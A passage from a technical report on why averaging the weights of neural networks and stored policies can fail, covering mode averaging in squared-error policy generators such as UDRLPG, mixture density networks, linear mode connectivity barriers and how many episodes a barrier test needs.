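The example also has no spare units, while large networks often have many. Ziyin trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and found that the units in its last hidden layer formed groups whose members responded alike. Swapping two units from the same group changes very little, so averaging the network with the swapped copy is nearly harmless. Gelberg and colleagues prove that in networks with one hidden layer, the distance to the nearest reordered copy, relative to the length of the weight vector, shrinks to zero as the layer gets wider, but a copy in a random order is still far away.

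Spare units can make averaging much less harmful, as a wider version of the example shows. Suppose we replace each of the two units with 50 identical ones, each with a fiftieth of the outgoing weight, so that the policy is still a = −x. We then shuffle the 100 units at random and average the result with the original. At about half of the positions, both networks have the same kind of unit, so the average keeps its full contribution. At the others, the weights cancel to zero. The averaged network therefore has a gain of about 0.5 and a return of about −1.96, compared with −84.9 for the averaged two-unit network.

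*REPAIR* (2022) finds a similar weakening in averaged image networks. Their hidden units vary less and less with the input in deeper layers, even when the researchers align the original networks before averaging them.

Spare units help less as the number of copies grows. With n copies of the 100-unit policy in independent random orders, the gain of the average is about 1/n. Averaging ten copies gives a gain of about 0.1, which is too little to stabilise the system, and a return of around −27. So redundancy that protects a merger of two networks may not protect a policy generator trained by squared error, which can end up averaging many stored policies for a single command.

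## How a generator trained by squared error comes to fit the mean

Squared-error loss alone pulls a generator of any design towards the mean of the stored policies, as long as the generator is flexible enough to output that mean.

Let θ₁, …, θₙ be the weight vectors stored for a command c, θ̄ their mean, and g the generator's output. The difference between g and a stored vector has two parts: g − θᵢ = (g − θ̄) + (θ̄ − θᵢ). Squaring it and averaging over the stored vectors gives

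(1/n) Σ‖g − θᵢ‖² = ‖g − θ̄‖² + (1/n) Σ‖θ̄ − θᵢ‖².

The cross terms vanish because the deviations θ̄ − θᵢ add up to zero. The last term is the variance of the stored vectors, which the generator can't change. Only the first term depends on g, and it reaches zero only at g = θ̄.

In the worked example, the two equivalent controllers had the weight vectors (1, −1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1, −1). If the generator outputs either one, its squared errors are 0 and 16, averaging 8. If it outputs four zeros, both errors are 4. The four zeros give a policy that never acts and has a return of −84.9, yet its loss is half that of either controller, whose return is −1.04. For any set of stored vectors, outputting one at random gives twice the average squared error of outputting the mean.

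Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, derives the general form of this result. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, training by squared error leads to the conditional mean, which for a policy generator is

G(c) = E[θ | c],

the average weight vector among policies whose return is c. The loss that remains after training is the average variance around that mean.

In practice, the generator averages over policies with similar returns, even though two stored policies rarely have exactly the same return when returns can take any value. To fit each policy separately, it would have to switch between two distant weight vectors as the commanded return moved from 150.1 to 150.2, then switch back at 150.3. Networks learn such abrupt functions slowly, if at all.

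### A robot arm with two correct poses

Bishop's paper is about inverse problems, in which the forward direction has one answer but the reverse may have several. Generating policies from returns is an inverse problem, since each policy has one expected return but many policies can have the same expected return.

One of Bishop's examples is a robot arm with two links, 0.8 and 0.2 units long. The two joint angles determine the position of the arm's tip, but the arm can reach many positions in two poses, one with the elbow up and one with the elbow down. Averaging the joint angles of the two poses always gives a straight arm. For instance, if the elbow bends by a right angle in each pose, the tip reaches a target 0.82 units from the base. The averaged arm points at the target but is 1.0 units long, so it overshoots by 0.18.

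Bishop trained ordinary networks by squared error on 1,000 random poses to predict the arm's joint angles from the position of its tip. Where two poses were possible, the networks stretched the arm to its full length, as the derivation predicts. The best network had a typical (root mean square) positioning error of 0.0578 over the whole test set, which also included positions with only one valid pose.

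Bishop's remedy is a mixture density network, which outputs several candidate answers instead of one. Each candidate has a probability and a width, and together they form a mixture of bell curves. Training maximises the probability that this mixture gives to the correct answers in the data. A different candidate can then fit each pose, and the user picks the more probable one. With two candidates, the positioning error fell to 0.0053, less than a tenth of its earlier value.

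This remedy is harder to apply to weight vectors. Bishop notes that the network must output at least as many candidates as there are separate solutions for an input. Two candidates were enough for the robot arm, but a store of 1,000 independently trained policies may contain close to 1,000 arrangements, so the network may have to output nearly that many whole weight vectors.

### How UDRLPG trains its generator

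The method that Di Ventura and colleagues call UDRLPG, short for the title of their paper, uses plain squared error on weights. It belongs to upside-down reinforcement learning, an approach in which a network receives the desired return as an input and learns from past episodes how to achieve it. Most methods of this type output actions, whereas UDRLPG outputs a whole policy. Training begins with a buffer of random policies and their returns and then repeats these steps:

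1. The program samples policies from the buffer and trains the generator to output each policy's weight vector when given that policy's return. The loss is the squared distance between the two weight vectors.
2. It gives the generator a command c, and the generator outputs G(c). Commands typically rise over time, so that the generator has to produce better and better policies.
3. It adds random noise ε to every weight, because without noise the generator would explore very little. The resulting policy is G(c) + ε.
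4. It runs this policy and measures the return.
5. It stores the policy with the return it achieved, discarding the original command. A policy that should have reached 200 but reached 120 is a correct answer to the command 120.

The buffer sorts policies into buckets by return. Most policies are bad early in training, so uniform sampling would mostly train the generator to produce bad ones. With buckets, the program can set how often it samples each range of returns, regardless of how many policies the range contains. Di Ventura and colleagues compared four ways of sampling from the buffer and found that the buckets, together with a weighting of the samples, were crucial for stable training. But sampling from a bucket more often does not change the mean of the policies inside it, so it can't by itself prevent mode averaging.

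Di Ventura and colleagues tested UDRLPG on three simulated control tasks, with 20 runs each. They compared it with DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains a single policy, and with GoGePo, a generator by Faccio and colleagues that learns from a second network's estimate of each policy's return. On InvertedPendulum, a pole-balancing task, UDRLPG reached the maximum return of 1,000 but took longer than both alternatives. It reached about 300 on Swimmer, against 320 for GoGePo, and matched GoGePo on Hopper with about 2,070. Its final returns varied more between runs than GoGePo's on InvertedPendulum and Swimmer. Di Ventura and colleagues attribute the extra variance to UDRLPG's lack of a second network, but the results don't show whether averaging also contributes.

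They also gave trained generators a range of commands and ran each resulting policy for 10 episodes. The returns followed the commands closely, even when the commanded return had not occurred in training. This is fairly good evidence that there was no severe mode averaging at the end of training. However, the curves are averages over five runs, so overshooting a command in one run could cancel out undershooting it in another.

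A generator can produce a poor curve for reasons other than averaging weights. On InvertedPendulum, Faccio and colleagues' generator tended to jump from low to high returns, with little in between. It does not learn by imitating stored weights, so averaging them can't be the reason. Faccio and colleagues suggest that some intermediate returns may be hard or impossible to achieve, for instance when the best policy is much simpler than a slightly worse one.

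### Does initialisation explain why UDRLPG works?

Di Ventura and colleagues expect the generator to fit the mean whenever the buffer holds two or more policies for a command. They write that learning may degrade if the mean has a different return, but report that this does not happen often.

They suggest that the hypernetwork may learn how policy weights are structured from the first policies in the buffer, and that its initialisation may bias it towards one order and scale of the hidden units. Later policies would then be variations on that arrangement, and those with similar returns would rarely have very different weights. The paper's conclusion presents the effect of initialisation as an observation, but none of the experiments isolates it, since the only component they vary is the buffer's sampling strategy.

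Initialisation alone can't keep a generator from fitting the mean. For a fixed buffer, the output with the lowest loss is the mean of the stored policies, whatever weights the generator started with. A generator trained for long enough on independently trained policies would therefore drift towards their mean, even if its initialisation favoured one arrangement. Initialisation can help only by influencing which policies enter the buffer.

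Averaging may well work in UDRLPG, because the generator produces its own training data. This is an inference from the training steps, and Di Ventura and colleagues did not test it. After the random starting policies, every policy in the buffer is an output of one generator plus noise. Suppose the generator outputs θ₀ ten times for the same command, and noise with standard deviation σ is added each time. The ten policies average to θ₀ plus noise of about σ/√10 per weight. Separate training runs can leave one network's fifth hidden unit doing the same job as another's twenty-second. The added noise doesn't rearrange the units in this way, so averaging mostly removes it.

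Averaging can even show the generator how to improve. If the noise is small, the return changes almost linearly:

J(θ₀ + ε) ≈ J(θ₀) + a·ε,

where a is the gradient of the return with respect to the weights. Now take all the perturbed policies whose return is higher by r. Their noise vectors differ in many directions, but the parts at right angles to a cancel in the average, leaving

E[ε | a·ε = r] = r·a/‖a‖².

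Adding this mean change to θ₀ raises the return by exactly r. So when the noise is small, the mean of the stored policies has the return they were stored for, and squared error on weights is a sound method.

If the program draws the random starting policies independently, they have no arrangement in common. With enough of them, the mean for each command approaches a network in which all hidden units of a layer are identical. The generator can therefore learn very little about a useful arrangement from these policies as a group.

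A more likely source is the few policies that first reach a new, higher return. When the buffer holds only one policy near a command, the mean is that policy, and the generator can copy its arrangement. The generator's later outputs near that command are then variations on the copy. The arrangement could also come from the generator's initial output, if training does not erase it. Either way, one arrangement would spread through the buffer because the generator keeps training on its own output.

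Randomly shuffling each policy's hidden units before storing it could test this, since the shuffle changes neither the policy's actions nor its return. If UDRLPG then failed, that would show that its success depends on the stored policies sharing an arrangement of hidden units. Separately, running UDRLPG with several hypernetwork initialisations would show how much the starting weights matter.

Language models provide some indirect evidence. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied hypernetworks that turn a document into an adapter, a compact set of weight changes for a larger model that otherwise stays fixed. They measured the cosine similarity between adapters for different documents, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. It averaged 0.14 for one hypernetwork and 0.89 for another, but at most 0.025 for adapters trained separately.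 One generator's outputs can therefore be much more alike than separately trained adapters. However, all the adapters modify a model whose hidden units already have a fixed order, so differences in order do not explain why the separately trained adapters are so dissimilar.

*Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) also warns that averaging the weights of networks that estimate future rewards may work only if all the networks lie in the same local region of weight space. It recommends starting each new network from the previous one. UDRLPG's feedback loop may have a similar effect, though nobody designed it to.

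### Same function and same return

Two policies that earn the same total reward may be equivalent copies, or they may behave differently. Alignment can fix averaging only for copies, because it does not change what a network does.

An example in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) gives a case in which only the behaviour differs. The state of the system is a list of three numbers that should all be zero, and at each step the policy adds a correction to each. The policies are linear, so there is nothing to reorder or rescale. Under the two policies, the next state is

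- policy 1: (10x₃, x₁, 0)
- policy 2: (10x₂, 0, x₁)

Suppose the system starts at (1, 0, 0). Policy 1 moves the error to the second position, and one step later the error is gone. Policy 2 does the same through the third position. If the return is minus the sum of the squared errors over 10 steps, both policies score −2.

The mean policy moves half of the error to the second position and half to the third. Policy 1 would multiply an error in the third position by 10, but no error reaches that position when policy 1 is used alone. The same is true of policy 2 and the second position. The mean policy multiplies an error in either position by 5, so the two halves, 0.5 each, together put an error of 5 in the first position. The error grows fivefold every two steps, and the return is about −610,000.

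Since the policies are linear, averaging their actions instead of their weights would give the same result.

Averaging different behaviours can make performance arbitrarily worse. *Convergence and sample complexity of gradient methods* (2019) gives two mirror-image linear policies for a system with two state variables. As one number in the example shrinks towards zero, the cost of each policy stays bounded while the cost of their midpoint grows without limit.

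A generator can average different behaviours even if all its policies share one arrangement. Faccio and colleagues point out that many behaviours may satisfy the same command, so a method that fits a single answer may fail. For instance, a simulated hopper might earn a mediocre return by moving quickly and falling early, or by moving slowly for the whole episode. If exploration finds both behaviours, UDRLPG stores them under the same command. The near-linear argument does not cover this case, because it applies only when all the stored policies are small variations on one policy.

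The problem is probably worse for commands that specify mediocre performance than for those that specify the highest, because there are usually more ways to do a task badly than well. Good policies can still differ, as the robot arm's two poses do.

### Why the mean's return can also be too high

A generator that averages may also produce a policy with a higher return than the one commanded. In the worked example, the policy a = −kx multiplies the position by 1.2 − k at each step. A gain of 0.4 gives a factor of 0.8, so the object approaches zero gradually. A gain of 2 gives −0.8, so the object approaches zero at the same rate but switches sides at each step. Both policies have a return of −2.75. Their mean gain, 1.2, is the best possible and has a return of −1.00. A generator trained on these two policies would therefore produce the optimal policy when given a command for a return of −2.75.

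The same can happen on Cart-Pole. Suppose two stored policies ignore their observations, and their output biases make one push left almost every time and the other push right. The biases cancel in the mean policy, so it pushes left or right with equal probability. The stored policies last about 9 steps each, and the mean policy lasts about 22.

Whether the mean is too good or too bad depends on the policies that lie between the stored ones. These are better than the stored policies in the two examples above, but worse in the cases of the swapped controllers and the three-number system.

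Averaging may also raise the return by removing exploration noise. Faccio and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every weight, while the standard initialisation for their second hidden layer draws weights between −0.0625 and 0.0625. Noise of that size can easily make a policy worse. If UDRLPG uses similar noise, many policies in its buffer have low returns partly because of noise that averaging removes, and the mean may do better than any of them.

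A policy that normally scores 1,900 may have a lucky episode and be stored in the buffer with a score of 2,100. Such policies are more common among those with high recorded scores, so the policy generated for a command of 2,100 may fall short even when all the stored weight vectors are close together. Running each policy for more episodes before storing it would reduce this error, but not errors from mode averaging.

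In practice, averaging closely related policies seems to have mixed but moderate effects. In *Optimize Wider, Not Deeper*, Mustafaoglu, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeatedly made four copies of a policy, trained them on the same data in different orders and averaged their weights. Compared with ordinary training, the final return rose from 2,711 to 3,193 on Hopper but fell from 2,142 to 1,738 on Ant, a task with a four-legged body. The return was higher on three of the six tasks and lower on the other three. These figures compare whole training runs, so they don't show how each averaged policy performed relative to the copies that went into it. But they suggest that policies recently copied from the same one can be averaged over many rounds without the collapse seen in the worked example.

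An averaged policy whose return exceeds the command is useful if the goal is only to find the best policy, because UDRLPG stores it with its actual return and the generator can build on it. If the generator is meant to follow commands, however, a return that is too high is as much an error as one that is too low, and storing the new policy does not fix it. The new policy enters the buffer under its actual return, while the policies that caused the error stay under the commanded one. Their mean still has the lowest loss the next time the program gives the same command, until newer policies outnumber them or they drop out of the buffer.

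## Testing whether a set of networks can be averaged

The direct way to find out whether two networks can be averaged is to average them and evaluate the result. The usual test also evaluates other points on the straight line between their weight vectors,

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B,

where λ runs from 0 to 1 and the midpoint is at λ = 0.5. Two trained networks are linearly mode connected if performance on this line is never much worse than at its ends. (In this literature, a mode is a well-trained solution.)

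### The procedure

1. Draw random pairs from the set of networks.
2. For each pair, compute θ(λ) at 25 evenly spaced values of λ, including 0 and 1. With an odd number of points, the midpoint is one of them.
3. Evaluate all 25 networks on the same data or, for policies, over the same number of episodes.
4. Compute the barrier, which is how much worse the worst point is than the average of the two ends.
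5. Report the average barrier over the pairs, and how much it varies.

Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, used 25 points on each of 50 lines between 100 image classifiers. For a loss L, where lower is better, the barrier is

B = max L(θ(λ)) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)],

with the maximum taken over λ. Wang and colleagues give the counterpart for policies. Higher returns are better, so the signs change:

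B = ½[J(θ_A) + J(θ_B)] − min J(θ(λ)).

In the worked example, the two equivalent controllers each have a return of −1.04 and their midpoint has −84.9, so the barrier is 83.9.

Both formulas assume that the two ends perform about equally well. Suppose one policy has a return of 200, the other has 100, and the return falls steadily along the line between them. The lowest point is then the second policy, so the formula gives a barrier of 50 even though averaging did no damage. *Deep Model Fusion* (2023) instead compares each point with a steady change from one end to the other, which gives a barrier of 0. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) compares the worst point with the worse end, which also gives 0. This last method can miss damage, because it would still give 0 if the midpoint had a return of 110 instead of the 150 expected from a steady change.

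There is no agreed threshold below which a barrier counts as zero. Expressing the barrier as a percentage of the return can mislead, because the zero point of a return is often arbitrary. For example, adding a reward of 1 per step for staying upright makes the same drop a smaller percentage. A more stable measure divides the drop by the difference in return between the trained policies and a policy that acts at random or does nothing. On that scale, averaging the controllers loses the whole difference, because the averaged controller does nothing.

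### The gap between the mean policy and the command

A barrier measures only whether performance gets worse between two networks, but a policy generator has to produce a policy with a particular return. No point on the line between the controllers with gains of 0.4 and 2 performs worse than the ends, so the barrier is zero. Yet the return of their mean differs from a commanded return of −2.75 by 1.75.

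The test that matters for a generator is therefore

gap(c) = J(θ̄) − c,

where θ̄ is the mean of all stored policies whose returns are close to the command c. This test doesn't require a trained generator, because θ̄ is what squared error pulls any generator towards.

Lucky episodes can also cause a gap, so it helps to run the stored policies again and measure how much of the gap comes from luck. Suppose the policies stored with a score of 2,100 average only 1,950 in new episodes, and their mean policy scores 1,300. Of the −800 gap, −150 comes from lucky episodes and −650 from averaging.

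### Choices that affect the result

The midpoint is the right point to test if the goal is to merge two networks with equal weight. Kiss and colleagues note that the worst point is usually near it. Other points on the line matter when the networks have unequal weight. For example, if a buffer holds nine near-copies of one policy and one copy of another, the mean lies at about λ = 0.1. For the two equivalent controllers, the return is −1.46 there and −84.9 at the midpoint, so a good result near one end is only weak evidence that the middle is also good.

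Testing pairs is not enough if a generator will average many policies. In the 100-unit version of the worked example, averaging two copies gave a return of −1.96, but averaging ten gave about −27. With three networks, the loss can be low along the straight line between each pair but high at the mean of all three. A better test is to average groups as large as those the generator will have to fit.

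The number of independent networks matters more than the number of pairs. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) averages its barriers over all six pairs of four networks. Each network appears in three of those pairs, so one unusual network affects half the results. Kiss and colleagues avoid this problem by forming 50 pairs from 100 networks.

The measure of performance can also change the conclusion. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, image classifiers with four experts (parallel subnetworks) per layer had an average loss barrier of 0.12 on handwritten digits and 0.37 on small photographs. But the accuracy barrier was larger on the digits, at 27 percentage points, than on the photographs, at 14. For classifiers, it is best to report both loss and accuracy, on both training and test data. Results on training data show whether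 the averaged network still solves the problem the original networks learned, and results on test data show whether it works on new examples.

For policies trained by imitation, Wang and colleagues define a barrier in the imitation loss and another in the return. The imitation loss measures how far a policy's actions are from the correct ones in recorded episodes. It can badly understate the damage from averaging, because an averaged policy soon reaches states missing from the recordings. In the worked example, averaging the original controller with the swapped copy gives a total squared error of 1.04 on the states that the original visits. Averaging it with the copy that was also rescaled by 4 gives an error of 2.5 on the same states. The errors differ by a factor of 2.4, but the returns, −84.9 and −39,700, differ by a factor of almost 470.

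Averaging networks with batch normalisation also averages their stored means and standard deviations, which then no longer describe the sums that the new weights produce. According to *Continual Learning with Weight Interpolation* (2024), *REPAIR* improved averaged image networks by recomputing these statistics after averaging. The test should recompute them only if the finished system will. Small policies usually have no batch normalisation, but many policy programs rescale observations using a running mean and standard deviation. If each policy has its own, the two networks receive different numbers for the same observation, so the test has to use one mean and standard deviation for all the points.

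### How many episodes a test needs

Returns vary from episode to episode, so a small drop can be hard to tell from chance. If the standard deviation of a policy's return is σ, the average over n episodes has a standard error of σ/√n. Testing the midpoint means comparing one such average with the mean of two others, and the variance of that difference is

σ²/n + ½σ²/n = 1.5σ²/n.

Suppose the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of size D, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference where there is none. By the standard calculation, D must then be 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. Each of the three policies therefore needs

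n = 1.5 × 2.8² × (σ/D)² ≈ 11.8(σ/D)²

episodes. The gap to a command needs fewer, about 7.85(σ/D)², because the command is a fixed number and only the mean policy's return is uncertain.

For example, take Cart-Pole policies that last 150 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 40 steps:

| Difference to detect | Episodes per policy, midpoint test | Episodes, gap to the command |
|---|---|---|
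| 20 steps | 47 | 31 |
| 10 steps | 188 | 126 |
| 5 steps | 753 | 502 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many episodes. Starting every policy from the same set of initial states usually reduces the number needed for the midpoint test, because some of the random variation is then common to all three policies.

Searching for the worst of 25 points biases the estimate of its return downward. Even if all 25 policies were equally good, the lowest of 25 independent estimates would on average be about two standard errors too low. With 47 episodes per point, that is a false barrier of about 11 steps. Using one set of episodes to find the worst point and a second set to measure its return avoids this bias.

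Running more episodes does not remove all the noise, because tiny changes in the weights can also change the return sharply. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) studied simulated walking robots with a fixed starting state and no randomness, so a single episode gives a policy's exact return. Even so, one small training update often changed the return greatly. For some policies, up to roughly 10% of the possible updates cut the usual return by more than half, typically because the robot moved normally for a while and then made one misstep.

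*Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) measured the size of this effect for PPO, a widely used training algorithm. The standard deviation of the return after a single update was about 106 on Ant, 234 on Hopper, 265 on HalfCheetah and 799 on Walker2D.

A single point on the line may therefore be unusually good or bad compared with nearby points. Rahn and colleagues dealt with this by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0003 to the weights. A generator never outputs the mean exactly, so the average return of slightly perturbed copies is arguably more relevant. If returns vary as much around each point as Jabs and colleagues found, detecting a drop of 100 in the average return takes about 65 perturbed copies of each policy on Hopper and about 750 on Walker2D.

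### Why a curved path does not make the mean good

Two networks with a high barrier between them can still be connected by a curved path on which every network performs well. In 2018, groups led by Felix Draxler and Timur Garipov reported such paths between separately trained image classifiers. Draxler's method starts with the straight line and bends it, step by step, into regions of lower loss. Garipov's method trains a curve whose ends stay fixed. As *SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) explains, the program repeatedly picks a random position t on the curve and adjusts the curve to lower the loss there. The simplest smooth curve has one adjustable point m:

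φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ_A + 2t(1 − t)m + t²θ_B.

The middle of this curve is ¼θ_A + ½m + ¼θ_B. It equals the mean of the two networks only if m is that mean, in which case the curve is the straight line between them. Training the curve amounts to searching for a path that avoids the mean.

Such a path exists even between the two equivalent controllers in the worked example, (1, −1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1, −1), with the incoming weights first. Since the object never crosses zero, only the response to positive positions matters, and five gradual changes lead from one controller to the other:

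1. Lower unit 2's outgoing weight to zero, giving (1, −1, −1, 0).
2. Change unit 2's incoming weight from −1 to 1, giving (1, 1, −1, 0).
3. Move the outgoing weight of −1 from unit 1 to unit 2, giving (1, 1, 0, −1).
4. Change unit 1's incoming weight from 1 to −1, giving (−1, 1, 0, −1).
5. Raise unit 1's outgoing weight to 1, giving (−1, 1, 1, −1).

Every policy along the path has a return of −1.04, but the mean of its two endpoints is still the policy that never acts. The path curves around the region of poor policies, whereas training a generator with squared error moves its output into that region.

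Recent work casts doubt on some of the 2018 evidence but also provides stronger evidence for curved paths. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) report that a bug in Garipov's training script restricted the experiments to solutions that were already close together. They also ran Draxler's method four times on a pair of classifiers. The highest training loss on the path ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, compared with about 0.01 for a well-trained network and 2.3 for an untrained one.

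Their own method moves one network a short way towards the other, usually one layer at a time. It then rescales the weights to their earlier spread, trains briefly until the loss is low again, and repeats. On one standard image classifier, the training loss never rose above 0.006 along the path. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) extended the method to an image generator and to a model that matches images with captions, using one pair of networks for each.

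The rescaling step is needed because averaging shrinks the weights. Two unrelated weight vectors of equal length are almost at right angles, so their midpoint is about 0.71 times as long as either. But rescaling alone is unlikely to repair a bad average. Yao and colleagues point out that restoring the spread of the weights does not guarantee a low loss, so their method also trains the network at every step.

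The networks on a curved path are not necessarily rearranged copies of each other. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) stresses that they compute different functions and make different predictions on new examples. Zhao and colleagues, however, construct curves from continuous symmetries such as rescaling, along which the function stays the same. They also show that if such a curve bends only slightly, the straight line between its ends, where the average lies, stays close to the curve, which limits the barrier.

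Low loss on the straight line may not be enough either. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) examined straight paths between classifiers that had shared the first part of their training. Even where the loss stayed low, the curvature (how steeply the loss rises around a point) was higher between the two classifiers than at either one. Where the curvature is high, a generator that only approximates the mean can perform much worse than the mean itself.

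### What interpolation between policies has shown

The most direct evidence on policies comes from Rahn and colleagues. They trained policies with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units on four simulated robots, using TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions. For each robot, they saved 10 policies from each of 20 runs, or 200 in total. They then compared lines between policies from the same run with lines between policies from different runs.

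They first plotted returns along the line between policies, using a few pairs with similar returns. The line crossed wide regions of poor return when the policies came from different runs. They found no such regions between policies from the same run, even though at least 100,000 training steps separated them.

They then repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 500 pairs of each kind per robot and 100 points on each line. A point counted as a collapse if its return was less than 10% of the lower of the returns at the two ends. Collapses were far rarer within runs than between runs, and on average the return dropped almost not at all within a run. A smaller test on four Atari games, with at least 20 pairs of each kind per game, showed the same pattern.

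The collapse measure is too coarse to determine whether a generator can use the mean. A policy that loses 80% of its return does not count as a collapse, although it would fall far short of its command. The measure also counts points anywhere on the line instead of reporting the return at the midpoint.

The comparison also does not show why different runs fail to connect. Rahn and colleagues suggest that each run specialises in one family of behaviours. But separate runs also arrange their hidden units differently, and the experiment did not match up the units, so it can't distinguish between the two possible causes. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that classifiers, too, may rely on different features of the input when there is no good straight path between them.

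Wang and colleagues measured barriers between robot policies trained separately on the same demonstrations. Matching the hidden units made the barriers much smaller, so the units' different arrangements probably caused much of them. *Renaissance Robot* (2022) likewise calls plain averaging of separately trained policies ineffective because it ignores how their weights correspond.

Ahmed and colleagues also studied Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, again with policies that have no hidden units, whose average action was a weighted sum of the observations. For some pairs of policies on Hopper and Walker2d, the return rose steadily as the weights moved from the worse policy to the better one when a lot of randomness was added to the actions, but not when the actions were deterministic. They found no such pairs on HalfCheetah. A barrier test should therefore use the same amount of randomness as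 the finished policy.

Theory gives a more encouraging result, but mostly in a different space. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023), in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, first consider policies written as a table, with a probability for every action in every state. They prove that the policies above any given level of return form one connected set. Let μ₁(s) and μ₂(s) be the fractions of time that two policies spend in state s. Their path mixes the two policies' action probabilities in each state with weights proportional to

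αμ₁(s) and (1 − α)μ₂(s),

where α runs from 0 to 1. If policy 1 is in a state 9% of the time and policy 2 is there 1% of the time, the halfway policy gives policy 1 a weight of 0.9 in that state. The long-run average reward of the mixture is exactly α times that of policy 1 plus (1 − α) times that of policy 2, so it is never below the worse of the two. The proof assumes a finite number of states, all of which every policy keeps revisiting.

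A second theorem extends the result to the weights of neural networks, but only if the first hidden layer has at least twice as many units as the task has states. A layer of 256 units would be enough for at most 128 states, while even Cart-Pole has infinitely many. The theorem also requires activation functions such as leaky ReLU and does not cover ordinary ReLU or tanh. A connected set guarantees only that some path within it joins two policies. That path may be curved, so the theorem does not show that averaging the two policies' weights gives a good policy.

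There is much less evidence on policies than on classifiers. Researchers have measured barriers between classifiers across many architectures, datasets and network widths, and Kiss and colleagues trained 100 networks for each width they tested. For policies, the only large study in this report that compares pairs from the same run with pairs from different runs is by Rahn and colleagues, and Jabs and colleagues still listed the connectivity of policy training paths as future work in 2026. None of these experiments tests whether averaging the weights of a group of policies with the same return produces a policy that also has that return.

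## Training networks so that they share an arrangement

Two networks that start as copies have their hidden units in the same order and at the same scale, so averaging them at the start changes nothing. They then diverge as they train separately, by an amount that depends largely on whether the copies started from random weights, a partly trained network or a finished one.

### Copies of a partly trained network

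*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) measured this with image classifiers. The researchers trained a network for k steps, made two copies and trained both to the end, each with its own random order of training images and random image distortions. They then used 30 points on the line between the two trained networks to compute the barrier in classification error, and treated anything below 2 percentage points as no barrier.

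At k = 0, the copies share all their initial weights and differ only in the data they see. Only LeNet, the smallest network, passed the test. For the others, the error partway along the line rose to the level of random guessing. But the barrier shrank as k grew, and it disappeared well before the end of training:

| Network | Images | No barrier from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | the start | 0% |
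| VGG-16 | Small photographs | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | Large photographs | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | Large photographs | epoch 18 | 20% |

(An epoch is one pass through the training data.) These figures are for test images. On training images, ResNet-50 needed longer, and Inception-v3 still had a barrier at the largest k tested.

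A later split also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, which alone could have explained the result. To check, Frankle and colleagues gave the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 the full number of training steps after every split. The barriers were the same as before, so the result depends on the state of the network when it is copied.

A small network can't always be safely copied at its random start. ResNet-20 has 274,000 weights and LeNet has 266,000, but only LeNet could be copied at k = 0.

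In these experiments, the copies see different data throughout. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) instead trained copies on the same images in the same order, with only one small change to the weights of one copy. In ResNet-20, changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier by the end of training. Changes of the same size did much less damage when made 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large changes, about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, still had an effect.

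A barrier between such copies could mean that their hidden units traded places during training, or that they learned different functions. Kwok and colleagues reordered the units of one copy to match the other, and the barrier did not shrink. Their matching method may have missed a better order, but it does lower barriers between networks with different initialisations, so they conclude that the copies probably learn different functions. If that is right, aligning the copies afterwards won't help much, and it is better to split them later in training.

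Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start, using larger batches and choosing a wider, shallower network also made ResNets less sensitive to early changes. Weight decay and Adam, a common training algorithm, made them more sensitive. Even together, the two strongest remedies did not remove the barrier for changes made at the very start of training.

The same measurements would be useful for policies, because reinforcement learning adds another source of divergence. Once two copies act differently, they also collect different data. Rahn and colleagues made the closest comparison, but they compared successive versions of a single policy from one run, not copies that had trained separately.

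### How much the initial weights decide

In fully connected networks, where each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, the initial weights may already largely determine which unit will do what. Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022), in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, trained two such networks from different random weights to recognise items of clothing. They matched the trained networks' hidden units by how similarly the units responded to the images. They then reordered one network's initial weights to follow this matching and averaged them with the other network's initial weights.

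Each untrained network performs at chance, and reordering its units doesn't change that. But the average of the networks after reordering did significantly better than chance, and averaging more than two improved it further. Finding a suitable order took comparatively little training, and a method that uses gradients at the initial weights found equally good orders without any training.

Each hidden layer had 2,048 units, which can be ordered in about 10⁵⁸⁹⁴ ways, so choosing a good order from the data is itself a form of training. The result therefore does not mean that random weights can already recognise clothing. A more cautious reading is that two large random layers contain many similar units, and that training mostly develops these units where they are.

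The result did not carry over to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Averages of their reordered initial weights did not perform notably better than guessing. A barrier usually remained between trained convolutional networks even after matching, and it grew with the learning rate. Fully connected networks had no barrier after matching if they were wide enough. Policies that take a few numbers as input, such as joint angles, are usually fully connected, so they are closer to the case where matching removes the barrier than policies that take camera images.

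### Fine-tuned descendants of one model

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new data or a new task. By then the hidden units have settled roles, and fine-tuning usually adjusts the weights without reassigning those roles.

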